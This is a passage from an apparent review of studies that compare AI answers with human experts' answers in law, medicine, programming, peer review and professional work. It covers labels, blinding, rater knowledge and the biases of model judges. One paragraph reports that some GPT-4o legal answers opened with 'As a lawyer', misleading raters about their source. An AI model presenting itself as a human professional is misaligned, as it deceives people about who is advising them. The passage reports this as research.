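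The label could cancel out participants' preference for the detailed document. When that document carried the human label, it won on correctness 26 times and never lost, but with the AI label it won 7 times and lost 9. Law students seemed more affected than lawyers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The survey's questions referred to the "AI-generated document" and the "human-crafted document", so participants may have guessed what the experiment was about and answered accordingly.

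Schneiders and colleagues found that labels saying who wrote an answer could remove a model's advantage with lay people. They asked 100 British residents how confident they would feel acting on legal advice, on a nine-point scale. Without labels, GPT-4o's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. With accurate labels, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was no longer significant. The lawyers' average was 0.56 points higher in the group that saw labels, while GPT-4o's was 0.19 points higher. A second group of 78 people, who saw no labels, again rated GPT-4o's advice higher, at 7.08 against 6.82. A preference for longer answers can't explain this result, because the lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and GPT-4o's 124.

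Some newer results show smaller effects. In the preregistered experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants read health advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The attribution accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought a person should take it.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) described a randomized trial with internal medicine faculty. The doctors rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or a human. Doctors may be growing used to AI, or they may rely less on a label when they can judge the content themselves. The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and if it included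 few doctors, it could have missed a modest difference in adoption rates.

### When raters work out the source

Removing names only partly blinds raters, because those who recognize a model's style can still guess that a model wrote the answer. The effect on ratings depends on how often they guess correctly and how much the guess changes their choice.

Suppose that believing an answer came from a person adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning. When raters identify the two sources correctly, this counts against the model, and when they mix them up, it counts in the model's favor. If they are right in a share *p* of comparisons, the net change in the human win rate is

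10 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 10 × (2*p* − 1).

At 50% accuracy, which is guessing, the two kinds of error cancel out. The volunteers who rated the first version of ChatGPT correctly identified its answer in 90% of English pairs, which would give a bias of 8 points. When 110 of Schneiders and colleagues' participants judged who had written each piece of legal advice, the results implied a 59% chance of telling a lawyer's answer from GPT-4o's, which would give a bias of under 2 points.

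Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can bias a model's win rate in either direction. With an 8-point bias, a model that wins 75% of comparisons would have won 83% under perfect blinding if raters prefer human writers, or 67% if they prefer AI. The experiments with physicians' answers and legal documents suggest that raters usually choose the model's answer less often when they recognize it, so incomplete blinding would make its win rate too low. But Schneiders and colleagues cite research by Logg in which people followed advice *more* when they thought an algorithm had produced it, for tasks such as numerical estimates and forecasts. Raters who use chatbots every day and like them could have a similar preference.

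Raters can also mistake a person for a model. About nine in ten of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers recognized Claude as an AI, but 51% of those who had chatted with a person thought they had chatted with an AI. A person who writes polished, well-organized answers could therefore lose votes because raters suspect that an AI wrote them.

Asking raters afterwards to guess the source is useful, but the results are hard to interpret because the choice can influence the guess. A rater who trusts physicians may decide that the answer they prefer must be the physician's. Belief in a human author would then seem to have caused the preference, when the preference came first. Small groups are also a problem. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed human persuaders about equally whether they believed the persuader was a human or an AI, but warned that this comparison had little statistical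 power.

Randomly assigned labels avoid the problem if raters believe them. Researchers can also avoid mentioning AI at all, as Ruben and colleagues did when training their coders. Raters who don't know that a model wrote some of the answers have less reason to try to spot them.

Sometimes the text misleads raters about its source. Three of GPT-4o's 18 answers in the legal study began with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". Schneiders and colleagues removed these for the guessing task, but the people who rated the unlabeled advice had seen them. The phrases may have made GPT-4o's advice seem more authoritative, as if a lawyer had written it. They probably don't explain its whole lead of 0.49 points, because they would have had to raise the rating of each of the three answers by about three points on a nine-point scale.

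## Who rates, and whether raters notice errors

How much a rater's choice reveals about an answer depends on what the rater knows and how long they spend checking. For example, the phrase "As a lawyer" would probably impress a lay rater more than it would a lawyer, who can judge the advice itself.

### What each rater can judge

Suppose the advice in an answer is to phone the landlord tonight and demand a penalty of £25 a day. The tenant knows this landlord shouts at people on the phone, but not whether the penalty exists. A housing adviser knows the law but has never met the landlord. A lay bystander knows neither, and can mainly judge whether the answer is clear and polite. A model judge may be reliable on the law in general, but if it has learned the same false rule as the model that wrote the answer, it will miss the error.

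| Rater | Can usually judge | Often can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | Whether the answer fits their situation, and whether they could act on it | Whether it is correct, and what it leaves out |
| Lay bystander | Clarity and tone | Correctness, and the asker's situation |
| Expert | Errors, omissions and how serious they are | What the asker can manage, and points outside the expert's specialty |
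| Model judge | Whether claims match a document, across thousands of answers | The asker's situation, and errors it would make itself |

In studies that compare models with people, the raters are seldom the people who needed the answers. An exception is AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors. Authors can easily tell when a reviewer has misread their paper, but they are less reliable judges of criticism about something they misunderstood themselves. The labels may also have affected their ratings.

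### Agreeing on the winner but not on the errors

Experts can agree almost perfectly on which answer is better and still disagree about which answers contain errors. This happened in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study in which physicians outperformed ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment. Health professionals had sent the 70 questions to a hospital's drug information center in Hannover, Germany, in 2023. Three doctors with different levels of experience compared the center's answers with those of GPT-3.5:

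| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found an error in the physicians' answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.94 for preference but only 0.49 for whether an answer contained an error. By a rough calculation, 0.49 means that two raters gave the same verdict on about 80% of answers, compared with about 60% expected by chance.

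The 0.94 also needs care, because it matches an alpha calculated with the options labelled "answer A" and "answer B", where the physicians' answer could be either one. If the options are labelled "physician" and "ChatGPT" instead, the same choices give an alpha of about zero. The evaluators picked ChatGPT in only three of 210 choices, and apparently no two of them picked it on the same question.

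More experienced evaluators didn't always report more errors. The doctor with four years' experience reported fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with one year. The specialist reported the most, including more than twice as many in the physicians' answers as either colleague. We can't tell whether the specialist was more perceptive or stricter, because there was no answer key. The evaluators also counted some omissions as errors.

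The evaluators were coauthors of the study and nearly always knew which answer was ChatGPT's, which may explain some of their agreement. But ChatGPT did make some serious mistakes, such as describing tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that taking two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

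These evaluators could choose a winner without finding every error. Each gave the physicians' answers a median quality score of 5 out of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2. Missed errors are more likely to change the result when the two answers seem about equally good, or when the wrong one is better written.

### Time and knowledge to check

Programmers can often test an answer by running the code, but they still miss errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined GPT-3.5's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They checked each answer against the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Wrong code usually looked correct, because the cause was faulty logic in 48% of cases and faulty syntax in only 2%.

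That error rate describes a free chatbot from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current models. The study is still useful as evidence about raters. Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, each had 20 minutes to compare pairs of answers to as many as eight questions. They could run code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

Across 56 comparisons, the programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. They also rated human answers higher for correctness (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT's), so they noticed many of ChatGPT's errors. But they failed to recognize an incorrect answer 39% of the time. Seven said ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

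Kabir and colleagues also report that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred were incorrect. Random choices would have given about 63%, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference could easily be chance rather than a preference for wrong answers. Still, there is no sign that they preferred ChatGPT's answers more often when those answers were correct, even though ten of the twelve programmers named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

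Lack of time probably explains some of the missed errors. The programmers got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or four minutes for each pair of answers. The researchers spent about 216 hours on their own labeling, or 25 minutes for each ChatGPT answer.

Experts with more time seem to pay more attention to facts. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), freelancers with degrees in seven fields compared answers to Reddit questions, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and writing a paragraph to explain each choice. They preferred answers from GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to highly upvoted human answers 61.8% of the time.

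Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Experts named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer for being concise or specific.

Part of this difference may be because the experts' explanations were about three times as long and so had more room to mention accuracy. The two groups also judged different questions and different models. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

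An expert can also reward a doubtful claim because it makes an answer seem more complete. One question was why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides. GPT-3's answer mentioned hormones and exposure to the sun, while the human answer gave only a theory about hormones and tension in the scalp. The expert chose GPT-3's answer because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, but wrote in the same explanation that baldness is due to genes.

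### Three verdicts on AI peer reviews

Peer review is a good test of whether raters notice errors because they can check many of a reviewer's comments against the draft. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 drafts submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write detailed, constructive reports. Ten drafts had two reports, making 134 in total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed every draft.

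Three groups gave verdicts, but they were judging different things:

| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, as model judge | 134 pairs of reviews | Chose Claude's review in 132 pairs, with no consistent choice in 2 |
| Three former journal editors | 10 pairs each | Chose Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Authors of the drafts | The human report only | 65 of 74 rated it high or very high quality |

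The authors' ratings show that the human baseline was good, so careless reviewers can't explain King and Worthington's result. Nobody asked the authors to compare the two kinds of review, so their ratings don't show whether they preferred Claude's.

The editors didn't know which reviews came from AI. They also hadn't read the drafts (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026), so they could judge whether a criticism was clear and constructive but not whether it was true. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays the objection that the editors may not have been specialists in the drafts' subjects. The editors' 26 choices out of 30 give a win rate of 87%, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 95% if every judgment is independent, and a wider one if the editors saw the same pairs.

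In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also made its main choices without the drafts. When the researchers later supplied the drafts, it chose Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never consistently chose the human one.

The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from a separate check of claims against the drafts. It found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of Claude's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the human reports (15.9%). Claude had no web access or other tools for the reviews in this check. A claim counted as wrong only if the draft contained evidence against it, so the check could catch a misread table but would often miss a mistake about the field.

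Other results from 2026 are mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know the source of the reviews rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

### Judging reviews one comment at a time

A single rating of a whole review can hide bad comments among good ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists with specialties matching the papers spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They first marked whether each comment was correct and clear. They then scored correct comments from 0 to 2 for significance, and judged whether those with at least some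 significance had enough evidence. The last column shows the share of comments that were correct, highly significant and supported by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
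| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect comments than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct comments were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, while Claude and Gemini are about level with the top-rated human.

The scientists judged the models less favorably when they rated whole reviews. They rated GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than the top-rated human review in 48.6% of assessments, and the other two models' reviews in about 30%.

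The number of comments may explain the difference. The researchers limited AI reviewers to five comments per paper. Based on the published totals, GPT-5.2 averaged about four comments per review, of which 2.4 passed all three tests, while the top-rated human averaged about ten, of which five passed. An author who wants as many good criticisms as possible would prefer the human review, even though a larger share of GPT-5.2's comments were good. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI when they gave these verdicts, because they were asked to compare each AI reviewer with the human ones.

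The Harvard study found fewer errors in AI reviews than in human ones, while the *Nature* study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues found more in AI reviews than in the best human ones. The Harvard study used a newer model and didn't single out the best reviewer of each paper. In the *Nature* study, all three models were correct more often than the lowest-rated human. The two studies also defined errors differently, and a specialist can reject a comment that nothing in the paper contradicts.

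Two examples show why the rater's knowledge matters. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The comment described the paper accurately, but a specialist called it irrelevant because physicists at CERN keep that information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. Claude criticized an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models. But the paper had corrected for the bias, with an equation and several lines of explanation. An editor who hadn't read the paper could easily find Claude's comment specific and convincing.

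Experts can miss things too. GPT-5.2 read the computer code behind one paper and used it to show that the paper's description of its method was ambiguous. The scientist who judged this comment was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

The scientists often disagreed about which comments were wrong. A second scientist judged 908 of the comments, and the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. But most comments were correct, so two people who marked nearly everything correct would often agree even if they caught different errors. Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. If both scientists rejected comments at the same rate, these figures imply that when one called a comment incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

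Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82 and is less sensitive to how common each verdict is. AC1 summarizes overall agreement reasonably well, but the 36% figure is more relevant to whether experts notice the same errors.

### How model judges go wrong

Model judges can rate far more answers than experts can, but like human raters they have biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. In the Harvard study, reversing the order changed GPT-5.5's choice in only 2 of 134 pairs.

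A judge can be consistent and still choose badly, though. One that always picked the longer review would choose the same review in both orders. The experiment with news summaries showed that length bias is a real risk. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that in the Harvard study, Claude's advantage remained when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length.

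Model judges may also favor text that a model wrote. A judge from a different company, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for Claude's reviews, can't favor its own writing, but it may still favor AI writing in general. King and Worthington cite 2025 research by Laurito and colleagues that found such a preference, and tested for it by rewriting the human reviews in Claude's style. Turner reports that Claude's reviews kept their advantage. Style is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the judge may still favor the kind of points that models tend to make.

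The criteria can introduce a similar bias. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. King and Worthington report that Claude's reviews ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. Erz relays the criticism that a language model had drawn up these areas, so they might favor what AI reviews usually cover. If they did, ranking higher in every area is weaker evidence that Claude's reviews were better.

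Fluent writing can also mislead a judge. King and Worthington cite 2026 work by Fichtl and colleagues, who found that overall scores can overstate the quality of AI reviews that read well but are generic or have little basis in the manuscript. King and Worthington therefore checked individual claims.

### Checking a judge against people

Researchers validate a model judge by having people rate a sample of the same items and comparing the verdicts. They can then ask whether the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. On the 908 comments that two scientists had rated, Claude Opus 4.7 passed this test, or came close:

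| Agreement on | Two scientists | Claude Opus 4.7 and scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Significance | 59.9% | 56.7% |
| Evidence | 88.0% | 85.6% |

These percentages can make a judge look better than it is. The scientists marked about 89% of the comments correct, as estimated from their kappa, so a judge that called every comment correct would agree with them about 89% of the time without detecting any errors. Claude may have done much better than such a judge on the incorrect comments, but we can't tell from the 87.9%.

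The same problem affects the Harvard comparison. The editors chose Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgments, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The editors preferred the human review in only four judgments, which is too few to show whether GPT-5.5 can recognize a better human review.

It is therefore better to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each outcome. Sensitivity is the share of the model's wins, according to people, that the judge also gives to the model. Specificity is the equivalent share for the human responders' wins. A formula known as the Rogan-Gladen correction uses both to estimate the win rate that people would have given:

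corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and reports a win rate of 73% for the model, the corrected win rate is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%. The judge inflated the model's lead because it chose the model in 40% of the comparisons in which people would have chosen the human responder.

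Kim, Yoon and colleagues used this correction for a different task. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism in 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 pairs that people had labeled, it was right 92.7% of the time, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Even at that accuracy, false matches had a large effect on the measured match rate, because two human reviewers rarely made the same criticism. The corrected rate for pairs of comments from two human reviewers was 3.4%, and the formula implies that the uncorrected rate was about 6%.

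The correction's accuracy depends on the labeled sample. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4 made three false matches among 94 labeled pairs, so its true false-match rate could be noticeably different. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals. For pairs of AI and human comments, the result was 5.1%, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.0%.

No correction is possible for a judge that always picks the model. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, so the formula's denominator is zero.

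## How results differ by subject

Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to volunteer physicians' answers in 78.6% of comparisons on questions from Reddit's medical forum. On questions about drug treatment, three doctors almost never preferred ChatGPT's answers to those from a hospital's information center. Both studies tested GPT-3.5. Results vary widely outside medicine too. Studies of different subjects usually also differ in their models, human responders and raters, so their results alone don't show that models are good at some subjects and bad at others.

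| Subject | Model and date | Human responder | Rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | GPT-3.5, December 2022 | Volunteer physicians on Reddit | Health professionals | ChatGPT preferred in 78.6% |
| Drug treatment | GPT-3.5, questions from 2023 | Hospital drug information center | 3 doctors | Physicians preferred in 98.6% |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | GPT-3.5, September 2023 | Mainly specialists, in a published book | 3 doctors, 3 patients | ChatGPT preferred in 48.4% |
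| Autism | GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, August 2023 | Physicians on a paid platform | 3 senior physicians | Physicians 46.9%, ChatGPT 34.9%, ERNIE Bot 18.3% |
| Cancer, patient education | GPT-4, mid-2024 | 17 oncologists | 3 oncologists, 20 patients | About level |
| Cancer, treatment decisions | GPT-4, mid-2024 | 17 oncologists | 3 oncologists, 20 patients | Patients trusted physicians' answers far more |
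| Programming | GPT-3.5, published 2024 | Accepted Stack Overflow answers | 12 programmers | Human answer preferred in 65% |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o, 2025 | Two college teachers | About 30 people, mostly trained in mathematics | Human answer favored on 12 of 16 questions |
| Chart design | GPT-3.5, May 2023; GPT-4, May 2024 | Users of a specialist forum | 210 online participants | Both models rated higher |
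| Professional work | Claude Opus 4.1, 2025; GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Experienced professionals | Professionals in the same occupation (2025 test) | Model won or tied in 47.6% (2025) and 84.9% (2026) |

Most of these models are obsolete, so the table can't show which subjects current models are good at.

### Three medical studies from China

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, the human answers came from a published book about inflammatory bowel disease (IBD). Eight specialists compiled most of it, with contributions from 55 other practitioners and five patients. The researchers put the book's 263 questions to GPT-3.5 in order, in a single conversation. When it misunderstood a question, they gave it a maximum of three hints. A question could be misunderstood because, for example, Chinese IBD doctors often use the word for "hormone" to mean one class of steroid drugs.

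The overall result was close to even, but the six evaluators had clear preferences on some questions. They agreed unanimously on 29 of the 263 questions, choosing ChatGPT's answer to 12 and the doctors' answer to 17. If they had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on about 8. Three of the evaluators were doctors who coauthored the study. They may have recognized some of the book's answers, because the research team had helped produce it. The other three were patients who hadn't read the book.

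The autism study, *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used 239 questions from 100 consultations on the Chinese medical platform DXY. Evaluators chose between answers from a physician, GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. Because they had three options, the study's percentages aren't directly comparable with a two-way win rate.

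If we drop the choices that went to ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT's win rate against physicians is 43%. This assumes that the evaluators who chose ERNIE Bot would have split between the other two answers in the same proportion as everyone else. The win rate would be 35% if they had all preferred the physician's answer, and 53% if they had all preferred ChatGPT's. Physicians probably did better than ChatGPT, but the three-way choice leaves some doubt.

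He and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from the one on Reddit. Some people asked for a specialist or for autism resources, and such questions have no standard answer. Patients had paid for their consultations on DXY, while the Reddit physicians were volunteers. He and colleagues also suggest that keeping patients' typing errors and dialect contributed, but this can't explain much of the difference, because Ayers and colleagues also entered people's original questions.

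The cancer study is especially useful because it compares two kinds of question while keeping the model, physicians and raters the same. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 records of patients' written consultations with 17 oncologists. They classified a record as patient education if the person wanted a symptom or test result explained, and as medical decision-making if the person wanted help choosing treatment. Three oncologists and 20 patients then rated the physicians' and GPT-4's answers, without choosing between them.

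| Share of answers rated | Education: physicians | Education: GPT-4 | Treatment: physicians | Treatment: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, by oncologists | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Fully complete, by oncologists | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| At least moderately complete, by patients | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, by patients | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |

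GPT-4 trailed physicians in accuracy ratings by 2.7 percentage points on education and 1.1 on treatment decisions. These ratings don't support Bai and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 was comparable to physicians on education but less accurate on treatment. The paper reports that only the treatment gap was statistically significant, but a chi-square test on its published counts gives the opposite result (*p* < 0.001 for education and about 0.10 for treatment).

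The evidence that GPT-4 did worse on treatment comes mainly from the patients, who trusted its answers much less and found them less complete. Oncologists found its treatment answers about as complete as the physicians'. They judged that 3.1% of GPT-4's treatment answers could lead to harm, compared with 2.0% of the physicians'. That difference, about one answer in 90, is too small to explain such a large loss of trust.

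The way the researchers collected the answers may have contributed. They gave GPT-4 the patient's messages and medical details but not the physician's side of the conversation. If a physician had asked about side effects and the patient replied "only in the mornings", GPT-4 would have received only the reply. The researchers also removed GPT-4's recommendations to seek professional advice, which could have left gaps in its answers about treatment.

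### Mathematics questions and chart design

Alsayyad and Kadhem (2025), in *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?*, answered 16 questions that their students had asked over the years, and gave the same questions to GPT-4o. Their raters were mainly mathematics teachers and graduate students, with some people from fields such as physics and engineering. Raters could choose either answer, call them equal or reject both.

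The human answer was ahead on 12 questions and GPT-4o's on one, with no winner on the other three. Raters described GPT-4o's answers as short, abstract and better suited to specialists than to first-year students. When a student asked why infinity minus infinity isn't zero, GPT-4o replied in two sentences that such expressions are "indeterminate forms" and need further analysis. The human answer compared the sequence 1, 10, 100, 1,000 with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 to show that one can grow much faster than the other. Raters chose the human answer 60.7% of the time and GPT-4o's 32.1% of the time.

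GPT-4o might have done better if the researchers had told it who was asking. They deliberately used it as an ordinary teacher might, and later suggested that mentioning the students' level and asking for examples could improve its answers. They also labeled the human answer "A" every time, so a rater who worked out who wrote one answer could identify the rest. Some raters were friends of the researchers and might have recognized the researchers' style.

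GPT-4o's results also varied between tasks in the same mathematics course. For the syllabus, 50% of raters thought GPT-4o's version better addressed the aims of the course, and 36.7% chose the human one. For slides on limits, a topic in calculus, 59.4% preferred the human version and 31.3% preferred GPT-4o's.

Models did better on questions about how to design charts. *Understanding Why ChatGPT Outperforms Humans in Visualization Design Advice* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) sampled 35 questions from VisGuides, a forum where people ask for feedback on their charts. Online participants compared a forum user's answer side by side with one from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on a five-point scale. On average, they favored both models on all seven measures, which included clarity, depth, actionability and overall quality.

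The models outscored forum users most on coverage, breadth and overall quality. Participants praised forum users for "targeted and specific tips" and for drawing on experience, but complained that their answers lacked depth, went off topic or had no numbered points. Forum users cited sources, which the models almost never did.

### Professional work in GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers the widest range of subjects. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on their own work and supplied a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task took them seven hours on average.

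For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's work with the models'. They spent more than an hour on an average comparison, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The table shows how often a model won or tied:

| Published | Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.4% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
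| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Fortune (2025) reported the result for GPT-5.2, and the 2026 figures are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

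Because the scores include ties, the share of comparisons a model lost is easier to interpret. GPT-4o lost 87.6% and GPT-5.5 lost 15.1%. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable, models went from far behind the human answers to clearly ahead of them in a few generations. Differences of two or three points between the top models mean much less, because with 220 tasks the margin of error for a score near 85% could be almost 5 points either way.

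OpenAI has released stronger models since then, but not all of its later results include people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports scores from GDPval-AA, a version of the test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses blind pairwise comparisons to give models Elo scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, which implies that Sol would win about 81% of comparisons between the two. But the published scores include no human professionals, so they don't show how often Sol would beat one.

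GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do. Its tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and don't require talking to a client or colleague. A professional may spend much of the day working out what the client needs.

### When the human responder knows more

A doctor who has treated a patient for years can use facts that the patient's message leaves out. If this background explains the differences between subjects, models should do worse when an answer depends on the asker's history. The patients' ratings in the cancer study fit this explanation. Explaining a scan report requires little beyond the report, but choosing the next treatment depends on how the patient responded to earlier ones. GPT-4 received the medical details in each record, but some patients were already seeing these oncologists, who may have known more than the record contained.

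Context matters in professional work too. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context for GDPval tasks, its performance fell.

The most important factor in a comparison is whether the human responder knows something the model doesn't, which depends on the setting as much as the subject. The physicians on Reddit had only a stranger's post to work from, and so did ChatGPT. The IBD book was written for general readers, so its contributors had no individual history to draw on either. A housing adviser who has seen the tenant's contract has an advantage over a model that hasn't, but an adviser who answers letters in a newspaper may not have that advantage.

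This explanation fits the chart study less well. GPT-3.5 received the questions without their images, yet participants still preferred its answers to those of forum users. Perhaps many questions didn't depend on the image, or participants didn't notice when advice was too general for the chart. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Whether raters can check for errors

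A model that makes plausible mistakes should lose more often when raters can catch them. GPT-3.5's losses on programming and drug treatment fit this prediction, since programmers could run the code and doctors knew the drugs. But checking hurts a model's ratings only if the model makes more or worse mistakes than the human responder. In 2026, researchers checked peer reviews against the drafts and found fewer errors in Claude's reviews than in the human ones.

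Errors don't seem to explain GPT-4o's losses in introductory mathematics, even though trained raters can easily check answers there. The human answer about infinity includes the false claim that subtracting one infinity from another of the same "power" gives zero. For example, the sequences 6, 7, 8, ... and 1, 2, 3, ... grow equally fast, but their difference is always 5. GPT-4o's shorter answer was correct, but most raters preferred the human one, probably because a student could learn more from its example.

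Graders in GDPval also rewarded more than accuracy, even with an hour for each comparison. In the first test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than GPT-5. Claude stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly. A badly laid-out slide deck can be unusable for a client, so the graders weren't necessarily wrong to reward layout.

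Some errors can be hard to find even in a subject where most are easy to check. The tenant's adviser may know the rules on deposits but have to look up an unusual clause in the contract. To test this explanation, researchers would have to record which errors raters could have caught, rather than assume that every question in a subject is equally easy to check.

### What a long answer costs the reader

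Extra paragraphs may annoy someone who needs a quick instruction, but a student may need them to understand the idea. This could help explain why ChatGPT's long medical answers lost to the human ones in HC3. It also fits the mathematics study, where most raters welcomed the detailed human answers and found GPT-4o's too brief, though a few thought the human answers would bore or confuse students.

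The chart study is a better test because it includes models whose answers differed in length. GPT-3.5's answers were about twice as long as those from GPT-4 and forum users. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on coverage, breadth and depth, but worse on clarity, actionability and overall quality. This suggests that the extra length added content without improving the answers overall. But GPT-4 was also more capable and could see the charts, so the difference may have little to do with length.

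GPT-4 beat forum users with answers of about the same length, so its lead must have come mainly from something other than length. Ahn and Kim found that ratings of coverage and relevance best predicted overall quality, and concluded that participants didn't simply reward long answers. However, the same people gave all the ratings, so someone who liked an answer may have scored it highly on everything.

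None of these three studies measured how long people would take to read an answer in real use. Reading time may matter in an emergency or a busy clinic, but there is little direct evidence that it explains why results differ between subjects.

### When warmth is part of the service

In the autism study, evaluators chose physicians' answers more often than GPT-4's and rated them as more useful (3.54 out of 5 against 3.40). GPT-4 still scored higher for empathy, as models often do, averaging 3.64 against the physicians' 3.13. A higher empathy score therefore doesn't always lead evaluators to prefer a model's answers, even on a subject where people may want comfort as well as information.

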